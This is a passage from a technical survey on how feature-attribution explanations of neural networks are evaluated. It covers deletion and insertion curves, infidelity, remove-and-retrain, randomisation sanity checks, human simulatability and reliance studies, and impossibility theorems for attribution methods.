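| Order | Scores during deletion | Total | Scores during insertion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 (gradient) | 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 2.0 | 0.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 2.6 |
| x1, x2, x3 (integrated gradients) | 1.2, 0.2, 0 | 1.4 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 3.2 |
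| x1, x3, x2 | 1.2, 1.0, 0 | 2.2 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.2 | 3.4 |

Integrated gradients beats the gradient on both tests, but the third order is the best on insertion and the worst on deletion. Because x1 and x2 can replace each other, restoring one adds nothing to the score once the other is back, and the score drops sharply only after both are removed.

Both tests use only the order of the features, so they cannot detect large errors in the attribution scores when the order is correct.

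### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues designed two measures for rationales, sets of words that an algorithm marks as the evidence for an output. For a rationale R,

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A good rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the marked words should lower the model's score. Its sufficiency should be low, despite the name, because the score should stay high when the model receives only those words. To apply these measures to an attribution, researchers usually take its k highest-ranked features as the rationale.

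| Features in the rationale | Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | gradient | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| x1 | integrated gradients | 0 | 0.2 |
| x3 and x1 | gradient | 0.2 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With one feature, the gradient's ranking is better on comprehensiveness and integrated gradients' ranking is better on sufficiency. With two features, both results reverse. DeYoung and colleagues also average over rationales of several lengths, from 1 to 50 per cent of the words. This avoids choosing one length, but the average can hide such reversals.

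### Infidelity

Infidelity takes the size of each attribution seriously. It treats the attributions as a prediction of how much the score will fall when the input changes, and averages the squared error of that prediction:

Infidelity = E[ (Σ_i φ_i·I_i − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

Here I is a random change that the researcher subtracts from the input. For example, to remove x1 from the input (1, 1, 1), the researcher subtracts I = (1, 0, 0). A lower score is better.

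If the changes remove one input at a time, the output falls by 0 for x1, 0 for x2 and 0.2 for x3. Gradient × input predicts these falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Integrated gradients predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so its infidelity is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.17. If the changes remove two inputs at a time, the output falls by 1.0 for x1 and x2 and by 0.2 for each of the other pairs. Integrated gradients predicts 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7, for an infidelity of about 0.17, while gradient × input predicts 0, 0.2 and 0.2, for an infidelity of about 0.33.

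A related measure, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of inputs of a fixed size and correlates the falls in output that the explanation predicts with the actual falls. When one input is removed at a time, gradient × input gets the best possible score, 1, and integrated gradients gets the worst, −1. When two are removed at a time, the scores swap.

A misleading explanation can also have a perfect infidelity of 0. For pairs, the only attributions that achieve this are (0.5, 0.5, −0.3), which count the fence as evidence against a horse although it always raises the score. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced the measure, shows that many existing methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes. A method may therefore have low infidelity only because the researcher tested it on the kind of change it was built around.

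### Unfamiliar inputs and replacement values

All these measures assume that the score falls because the network has lost information. Hooker and colleagues tested this assumption on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information a classifier needs. The original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

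The replacement value can also change which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, used deletion to compare more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced pixels in 11 ways, including with zeros, average values and random noise. The ranking of the methods varied widely with the replacement, for both a convolutional network and a transformer. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look best by choosing a suitable replacement.

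Insertion gave steadier rankings on the convolutional network, but because of a flaw in the test. The test begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, and on average 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were still far from anything in the training data. Insertion therefore rewards methods that quickly bring the image closer to the training data. Most of the deletion score came from more familiar images. Other researchers had suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that the difference also depended on the replacement values.

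The problem arises even in a linear model, such as the earlier model of a person's capital, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Setting x1, the larger investment, to zero lowers the capital more than setting x2 to zero, which supports gradient × input. But adding random noise to x2 changes the capital about ten times as much as adding equally strong noise to x1, which supports the gradient. Picard and colleagues tried to prove a similar result for all linear models, but their proof contains a slip. They add noise between 0 and 1, which raises the score when a weight is positive, so the lowest deletion total comes from reversing the gradient's order. They are still right that the best order depends only on the weights when noise is added, whereas it also depends on the inputs when they are set to zero.

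Filling the removed region with realistic content makes the image less unfamiliar but can restore the evidence. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator will probably replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each network that brings the activations just before its last layer as close to zero as possible. At the same degree of unfamiliarity, this image removed more information than the usual replacements, but that alone does not show that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is correct.

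### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top t per cent with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images:

ROAR(t) = accuracy, on the altered test images, of a network trained on the altered training images

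Lower accuracy is better because it suggests that the method found the pixels that matter. Each setting uses five separately trained networks to average out random variation between training runs.

The first test of the procedure used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed in that order, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

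On photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than the individual maps it averages. But a version that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better than random, as did VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients.

Li and colleagues object that retraining tests a different model. They think retraining helps explain how a type of network learns from its data, but is less useful for explaining one trained network. Hooker and colleagues concede that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. This argument is weaker when accuracy does not fall. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by the source tag, and a heatmap correctly marks the tag. A network retrained without tags could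 learn to recognise the horses themselves and be just as accurate, so the correct heatmap would get a poor ROAR score.

A fall in accuracy can mislead too. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps without using the model or the images. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the average result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant meant to reduce the confounds in removal tests.

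The likely reason is that blurred maps remove connected regions, which lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed half of each image and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71 per cent when they removed random pixels and 28 per cent when they removed one random rectangle, although neither choice depended on a model.

They also give a counterexample with two inputs, only one of which determines the label. A map that marks this input for every model contains no information about any of them, but removing the input reduces the new network to chance accuracy, which is the best possible ROAR result. ROAR therefore partly measures which pixels are useful for the task, whether or not the explained network uses them.

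### Randomising weights or labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, change the model instead of the input. Their weight test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compares the new heatmap with the original:

similarity( φ(trained network, x), φ(randomised network, x) )

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares a method's explanations of a trained network with its explanations of a randomised one, using rank correlation and two measures of image similarity. If the explanations stay similar, the method is not responding to what the network learned. In the label test, a second network is trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. An explanation of what the original network learned about horses should look different for a network that has only memorised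 random labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test, and its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without a network.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the attribution maps. After they randomised the network's top layers, the signed attributions had almost no correlation with the original ones, but the absolute values stayed similar, and a bird in the photograph remained visible. With a black baseline, both methods assign zero to a black background in every network, so the outline of the object survives.

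Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should depend on a model's weights but object to ranking explanation methods by these checks. Pure noise scores extremely well on them, because two unrelated noisy maps have almost no similarity. The gradient's speckled heatmaps may therefore pass partly because they are noisy.

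They also argue that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay the same after randomisation. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers ignore an input, the upper layers can't respond to it. The three-input network shows a similar effect. Suppose the output weights of −1 and 0.2 are replaced with random weights of 0.7 and 0.4. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) changes from (0, 0, 0.2) to (0, 0, 0.4), because the first hidden unit is off and its output weight has no effect on the gradient. Scaled to the same brightness, the two heatmaps are identical, so the gradient would fail the test even though it is correct for both networks. Integrated gradients would change from (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) to (−0.35, −0.35, 0.4) and pass.

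The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that both guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient passed.

Binder and colleagues found that the weight randomisation test disagreed sharply with the removal test. When they covered parts of photographs with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Both results could be right, because a method that always outlines the main object will do well in a removal test whenever the network relies on that object, even if the method ignores most of the network. Randomisation can detect such a method, but passing the test does not show that a heatmap marks the right pixels.

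### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also build a model whose behaviour they already know. In the BAM benchmark, they paste objects into photographs of scenes and label each picture with both the object and the scene. A network trained to name the object should depend on the pasted object more than a network trained to name the scene does. In a trojan test, they add a trigger, such as a yellow square in the corner, to some training pictures and give those pictures a chosen label. The network learns to use the trigger, so a faithful explanation of that label should mark the trigger.

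In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two networks of the same design to answer questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In one network's training grids, every red square was to the left of the blue circle, so the network could ignore "left of" and count all the red squares. The other network's training grids also had red squares elsewhere, so counting them all gave wrong answers.

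To check that the first network had learned the shortcut, Belsare and colleagues tested it on the second network's grids. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 49 per cent overall, and to 8 per cent on some questions with two spatial conditions. It still correctly answered every question without a spatial condition.

They then tested explanation methods for models that combine images and text, by measuring the share of importance that falls on the objects that determine the right answer:

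Relevance mass = Σ_{i in those objects} |φ_i| / Σ_i |φ_i|

One method, MultiViz, gave a relevance mass of about 0.44 for both networks, so the measure could not distinguish them. MultiSHAP, which is based on Shapley values, gave a relevance mass of 0.689 for the shortcut network and 0.616 for the other, which made the shortcut network look slightly better. MultiSHAP marked every object with the right colour and shape, including those in the wrong place.

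These tests come closest to checking an explanation directly, but the correct explanation is known only if training worked as intended. Belsare and colleagues consider any importance assigned to an irrelevant object unfaithful, because changing that object cannot change the correct answer. But changing the object could still shift the network's score slightly without changing the network's answer, and a faithful explanation would then give the object some importance. Triggers and pasted objects are compact and easy to mark, so a method that finds them may still miss evidence spread across a whole image.

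Even complete knowledge of a model may not be enough to determine which explanation is right. The workings of the three-input network are fully known, yet the measures above rank the faithfulness of (0, 0, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) differently.

### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues say such disagreements arise because the general idea of faithfulness does not specify what an explanation means. Marking x3 could mean that the score depends on x3, which is true, or that x3 is enough to produce the score, which is false. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, and sufficiency tests the second.

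Shanklin and colleagues break a measure down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the change in score for each, and how to combine the assessments. They describe eight measures in this way and sort them by the kind of claim they test:

| Claim about the model | Measures |
|---|---|
| The attributions predict how the score changes | infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
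| Disturbing the marked features moves the score | comprehensiveness, deletion-type curves, noise added to the marked features |
| The marked features keep the score up, or the rest hardly matter | sufficiency, insertion, noise added to the other features |

If they are right, researchers should choose a measure that tests what people will take the explanation to mean, rather than look for a single best one. For example, someone searching for a shortcut wants to know what the score depends on, so sufficiency alone would be a poor choice.

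Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the eight measures share one concept of faithfulness and differ only in how they make it precise. That conclusion follows partly from which measures they selected, because their scheme admits only those that compare a fixed model's output scores. The scheme excludes ROAR, which changes the model, and it cannot represent the view that a faithful explanation must match the network's internal steps. People who hold that view disagree about the concept of faithfulness itself. The scheme also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since a measure can test the right claim on pictures that the network cannot handle.

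### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal and accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

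The notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and help the applicant qualify next time. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. One method in the official guidance similarly compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, though its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

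An explanation's purpose does not settle how to treat factors that interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

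Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case. But it would miss two problems if either were enough to trigger a penalty, just as occlusion missed the head and legs in the three-input network.

In the credit example, comprehensiveness ranks a third notice highest, one that cites late payments and one of the interacting factors. Removing these two reasons together lowers the log-odds by 7, more than removing any other pair, compared with 5.5 for the reasons in the Shapley notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how joint effects should count, and they do not examine whether the setting justifies how the method assesses and combines comparisons. A lender could therefore send the same applicant any of the three notices and cite a measure that ranks it as the most faithful.

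## Scoring explanations with people, and scoring how interpretable a model is

A refusal notice can be faithful to the credit model and still leave the applicant unable to work out how to get the next application approved. Only an experiment with people can show whether the notice helps. The lender may also want to know which of two credit models is easier to understand. A score for one model's explanations does not answer that, because it measures the explanations rather than the model.

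### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation, which differ in how close they come to real use:

- **Application-grounded.** Experts do the real task, for example doctors diagnosing patients, and researchers measure whether explanations lead to fewer errors. The comparison should include explanations written by people.
- **Human-grounded.** Ordinary people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output.
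- **Functionally grounded.** Nobody takes part. Researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, usually simplicity, such as the number of features in an explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider simplicity scores most suitable once experiments with people have shown that the chosen quantity matters. They add that the scores may also suit early-stage methods, or cases where experiments with people would be unethical. A short explanation can easily leave out too much. For the three-input network, the explanation "x3" is shorter than "x1 and x2", but x1 and x2 account for 1.0 of the 1.2.

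### Can people predict the model?

Most human-grounded studies measure simulatability, which here means how well a person can predict a model's output, whether or not they could step through its calculations. The benefit of an explanation is

gain = (share of outputs predicted correctly with explanations) − (share predicted correctly without)

In a forward test, people predict a model's output for new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see one input and its output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

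Suppose the three-input network labels a photograph "horse" when the score is above 0.5. If each input is 0 or 1, six of the eight possible combinations get that label, so someone who always guesses "horse" is right 75 per cent of the time. An explanation marks x1 and x2 as equally important. A reader who takes this to mean that either is enough will predict all eight labels correctly. A reader who thinks both are necessary will get only four right, two fewer than by always guessing "horse" with no explanation.

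In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested how well 32 students could predict the outputs of two networks, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students made 2,166 predictions, with explanations from LIME, anchors, a prototype network, a method that showed the steps to a different decision, or all four together. Half of the networks' outputs were wrong, so students could not succeed by giving the true answer.

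LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points (margin of error 8.83). Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.53 points in counterfactual tests (margin of error 8.55). None of the other results was significant. Hase and Bansal made twenty overlapping comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance, so neither gain is well established.

They also asked the students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. The ratings did not predict whether the students then got the answer right. The combined explanations were among the best rated but brought no clear gain. People's ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor measure of whether it helps them.

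The students always worked without explanations first, so practice could have contributed to any improvement. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided this by assigning different people to each condition. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks: a husky and wolf classifier that relied on the background, a classifier of leaves that laypeople cannot easily tell apart, and an ImageNet classifier that often confused two species of fox. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps.

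Colin and colleagues divide accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them, and combine the results from the three rounds into a score called utility. A utility of 1 means no benefit. Bold marks a significant improvement.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
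| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Heatmap made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, people predicted 84.1 per cent of the husky classifier's outputs correctly in the last round, compared with 62.9 per cent without heatmaps. No method helped with the fox classifier. Colin and colleagues suspect that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing that a network relies on the ears is little use if both foxes' ears look much the same. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike, but there were only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

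Methods with better deletion scores were not generally more useful to people, and some of the methods that scored best helped people least. Deletion scores depend heavily on the replacement values, so this does not show that faithfulness is useless to people. Colin and colleagues also measured simplicity, by how small a file a heatmap compresses to, and found that simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful only for huskies and wolves.

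### Explanations in words, and language models as test subjects

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a study in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They made each prediction after seeing GPT-4's answer to a related question, and again after seeing its explanation of that answer. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people predict the model, but confidence grew far more than accuracy. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

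Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as the test subjects. Hong and Roth's model judges gained much more from the explanations than the people did, by about 15 points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

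In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on such tests by asking language models to predict a classifier's outputs without any explanations or examples of its behaviour. Half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier when they did the task themselves. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

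Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops a language model from simply doing the task itself, but an explanation can then score well by leaking the hidden names. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that only revealed the name, for example that Class_0 was "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including this fake explanation in every such test to show how much of a score comes from leaked names.

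### Trust in wrong outputs

Someone who can predict a model's output may still not know when to believe it. Many early studies found that people made better decisions when a model explained its advice, but in the studies reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the model was much more accurate than the people. When the task was to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, for example, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the model alone 87.0 per cent, and the two together 74.6 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have improved their results.

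Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged book and beer reviews or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy was no better than when people saw only the advice and the model's confidence in it.

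More recent experiments with language models have had similar results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions along with a model's answers. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, though only three explanations did. The explanations gave reasons why the answer was correct and were not presented as accounts of how the model had reached it.

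In Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75 per cent of the cars. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that was not significant. Overall accuracy was therefore

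without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0 = 62.4 per cent

with explanations: 0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7 = 65.4 per cent

The improvement was statistically significant, but it depended on the advice usually being right. People who accepted all the advice would have scored 75 per cent. If the advice had been right for only a quarter of the cars, the same rates would have given scores of 47.5 per cent without explanations and 46.9 per cent with them. Mishra and colleagues conclude that explanations made people agree with the advice more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

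Experience with AI may affect how readily people accept its mistakes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had chosen correctly were shown a wrong AI suggestion with a text explanation. Those without AI experience switched to the suggestion in 73.3 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for those with experience. Warren (2026) found in *Show me the evidence* that people given explanations in words looked at the underlying evidence less often, although they did turn to it when an explanation seemed flawed.

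The effect is not universal. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports one study in which explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. In another, a form of support that included explanations did best at getting people to accept correct predictions and at helping them recover from wrong ones. Overall accuracy alone cannot distinguish these outcomes.

### Comparing units and heatmaps with human labels

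Li and colleagues compare models instead of explanations by keeping the explanation algorithm fixed and changing the model. The early measures they describe mostly compare what a network responds to with regions that people have labelled.

Network Dissection uses photographs in which people have labelled colours, materials, textures, scenes, objects and parts of objects. For each unit k of a convolutional network, it finds the region M_k(x) of each photograph x where the unit is strongly active. It then compares that region with the region L_c(x) labelled with a concept c:

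IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels where a unit is active and a concept's label also applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, the label "horse" covers 80, and 60 are in both, the IoU is 60/(100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. A unit counts as semantic if its IoU with some concept passes a threshold, and the network's score is the number or share of semantic units. The same type of network can score differently when trained on different data. Räuker and colleagues cite a study in which removing many of a network's weights, which ought to make it simpler, did not make its units more interpretable by this measure.

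The method can find only concepts that someone has labelled, and it gives a low score to a unit that responds to two unrelated things. A unit that is equally active on cat faces and car fronts has an IoU of at most 0.5 with either. Later versions therefore allow logical combinations such as "cat face or car front", which could raise this unit's IoU to 1. But a long enough list of alternatives would match almost any unit, so a high score means little unless the combination is short.

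Network Dissection uses the activations directly, so no attribution algorithm can distort them. But the network may not use the units that match a concept, so it could score highly because of units that hardly affect its output. Räuker and colleagues describe units that developers can remove without harming the network, and note that switching a unit off is a better test of its role.

The Pointing Game uses heatmaps instead. It counts a hit when the brightest point of a heatmap falls on the object that people have marked, and a miss otherwise:

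accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

A low score can occur because the network relies on other parts of the input or because the algorithm has misrepresented the network. The score is evidence about the network only if the algorithm is faithful; otherwise it measures the explanation's plausibility.

Even with a faithful algorithm, a high score shows only that the network uses the evidence people would choose, which does not necessarily make the network easier to understand. Overlap with labels does not seem to predict how useful an explanation is either. Colin and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did not correlate with how much explanations helped people make decisions.

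### Agreement with other models and with people

Consensus needs no human labels. It runs one explanation algorithm, such as LIME or SmoothGrad, on a committee of m models and combines their explanations by a vote. It then scores each model by how closely its own explanation matches the result. If the vote is a plain average, this is

c(x) = (1/m) · Σ_j φ(f_j, x)

score of model i = average over x of similarity( φ(f_i, x), c(x) )

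Li and colleagues report that Consensus and the measures based on labels largely agree for popular types of network. This may be partly because averaging the models' explanations cancels out their random errors, leaving the features most useful for the task. In ordinary photographs, those features are usually on the object that people would mark.

The reasoning fails when the models share a shortcut. Suppose two networks recognise horses by the fence and a third by the head, so their attributions for (head, fence) are (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The average is (1/3, 2/3). Cosine similarity, which is 1 for attributions in the same proportions, gives the fence networks a score of 0.89 against this average and the head network 0.45. Adding more fence networks would lower the head network's score further, even though that network hadn't changed. Consensus measures how typical a model is, so models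 that nobody understands can score perfectly if their attributions agree.

Other researchers compare a model's errors with people's on unusual images that were not in the training data. Two classifiers that are usually right will often agree by chance, so a suitable measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here agreement means that the person and the model are both right or both wrong. If each is right on 80 per cent of the images, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them. If they agree on 84 per cent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Li and colleagues cite comparisons in which the gap between people and networks was closing.

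Agreement between a model and people on errors is a more plausible measure of interpretability than agreement among models, because a person can predict a model that makes human errors by considering how they would answer. Poché and colleagues' language models seem to have succeeded in much this way. But such predictions require no knowledge of how the model works and could fail without warning on an input where the model and the person differ.

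In a more direct comparison, people would predict the outputs of both models, with the same explanation algorithm and an equal number of outputs of each kind. Without that balance, a model that labelled everything "horse" would score as the most interpretable.

### Automated scores for units and features

Researchers have largely moved from fixed lists of concepts to descriptions in words. Räuker and colleagues describe early versions in which a captioning system described the image patches that activated a unit. For language models, the usual procedure now relies on other language models and works equally well on units and autoencoder features. One model reads texts in which the unit is most active and writes a description d. Another sees only the description and predicts the unit's activation on other texts. The score is

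correlation( a(x), â(x, d) )

where a(x) is the actual activation and â(x, d) the predicted one. This is a simulatability test for a single unit, and it can cover far more units than people could label by hand.

The score depends on the unit, the description, and the model that makes the predictions. A low score may mean only that the first model wrote a poor description, and a more capable predictor could raise the score for the same unit. The predictor might also succeed with a description that no person could use, so a sample of the scores needs to be checked against people's predictions.

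Describing a unit's strongest activations can also hide its other roles. If the unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts responds more strongly to cats, the description may mention only cats, and the score will reflect the mistake only if the test texts include cars. The average score over all units doesn't measure how interpretable the whole model is. A larger language model needs more units to produce its predictions, so it could have a better average and still be harder to understand.

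## What feature importance cannot guarantee

Different attribution methods applied to the same output often identify different features as most important. Krishna and colleagues, whose comparison of six methods Sarpong and Commey cite, named this the disagreement problem in 2022. On the three-input network, the gradient and integrated gradients rank the inputs in opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −1.

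Some of the disagreement could come from preferences built into the methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such preferences in two text-processing networks, BERT and ModernBERT. They trained each network on randomly labelled sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks, and repeated the training with ten random seeds, which determine things like the starting weights. Because the labels were random, no word or position should have mattered more than another. They then recorded which item each of six attribution methods ranked first in each sequence.

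For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the start of the sequence. It scored 0.66, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients, on a scale where 0 means that every position ranked first equally often and 1 is the maximum. But integrated gradients was more biased towards full stops over commas, scoring 0.10 on a similar scale for the type of mark, compared with 0.01 for the gradient.

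Kamp and colleagues argue that if methods show different preferences on the same network, at least some of those preferences must come from the methods. This doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong. A network trained on random labels still computes a score, and that score could be more sensitive to the first item. The gradient would then correctly mark that item, while integrated gradients, which compares the input with a baseline, could correctly mark a different one.

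The method that differed most from the others also tended to spread its top choices least evenly, so Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that outliers are less reliable. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because if most methods spread their top choices fairly evenly, the method furthest from an even spread will also be furthest from the rest. Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment showed that agreement between methods does not guarantee reliability either.

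### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Using one method consistently would end the disagreement, but the user could still draw the wrong conclusion from its results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers users who want to know how a small change in a feature would affect the score. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help.

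A model with one input, t, is enough to show the problem. Suppose the applicant has t = 1, the baseline is 0, and the lender uses one of these two models:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 4t up to t = 0.5, then 2 − 2(t − 0.5)

| t | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(t) | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With only one input feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal that whole difference, so every complete method gives 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in t from its value at the input raises f and lowers g. Even a network with just two hidden ReLU units can compute g, as 4·max(0, t) − 6·max(0, t − 0.5).

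The reverse can also happen. Let h(t) = t for t ≥ 0.5 and h(t) = 3 − 5t for t < 0.5. Near t = 1, h behaves exactly like f, but its attribution is 1 − 3 = −2.

The general theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, in the sense that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties under mild conditions, and so does SHAP with random replacement. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for SHAP with conditional values but have not proved one. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

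- **A distant baseline.** At least some baseline values of the feature lie outside the small range around the input that the user is asking about.
- **A rich class of models.** The class includes models that behave in any specified way within that range and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this when the specified behaviour is itself made of straight lines.

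The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the rising models, and sensitivity is the lowest probability over all the falling ones. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1, because it is right half the time in both cases.

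To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues build two models, one whose score rises with the feature near the input and one whose score falls. They then change each score's slope farther from the input until the change in the baseline score brings the feature's attribution to 0. The user sees the same 0 for both models, so she has to treat them alike. If she answers "falling" with probability q, she is right about the falling model with probability q and about the rising model with probability 1 − q, so the two probabilities add up to 1. This works even when features don't interact.

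Later papers misreport this result. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write that no method can be both complete and linear, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that integrated gradients and SHAP are both. Sarpong and Commey write that the theorem proves no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. But the theorem limits what a user can infer from an attribution, even if everyone uses the same method.

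### Worst cases and trained networks

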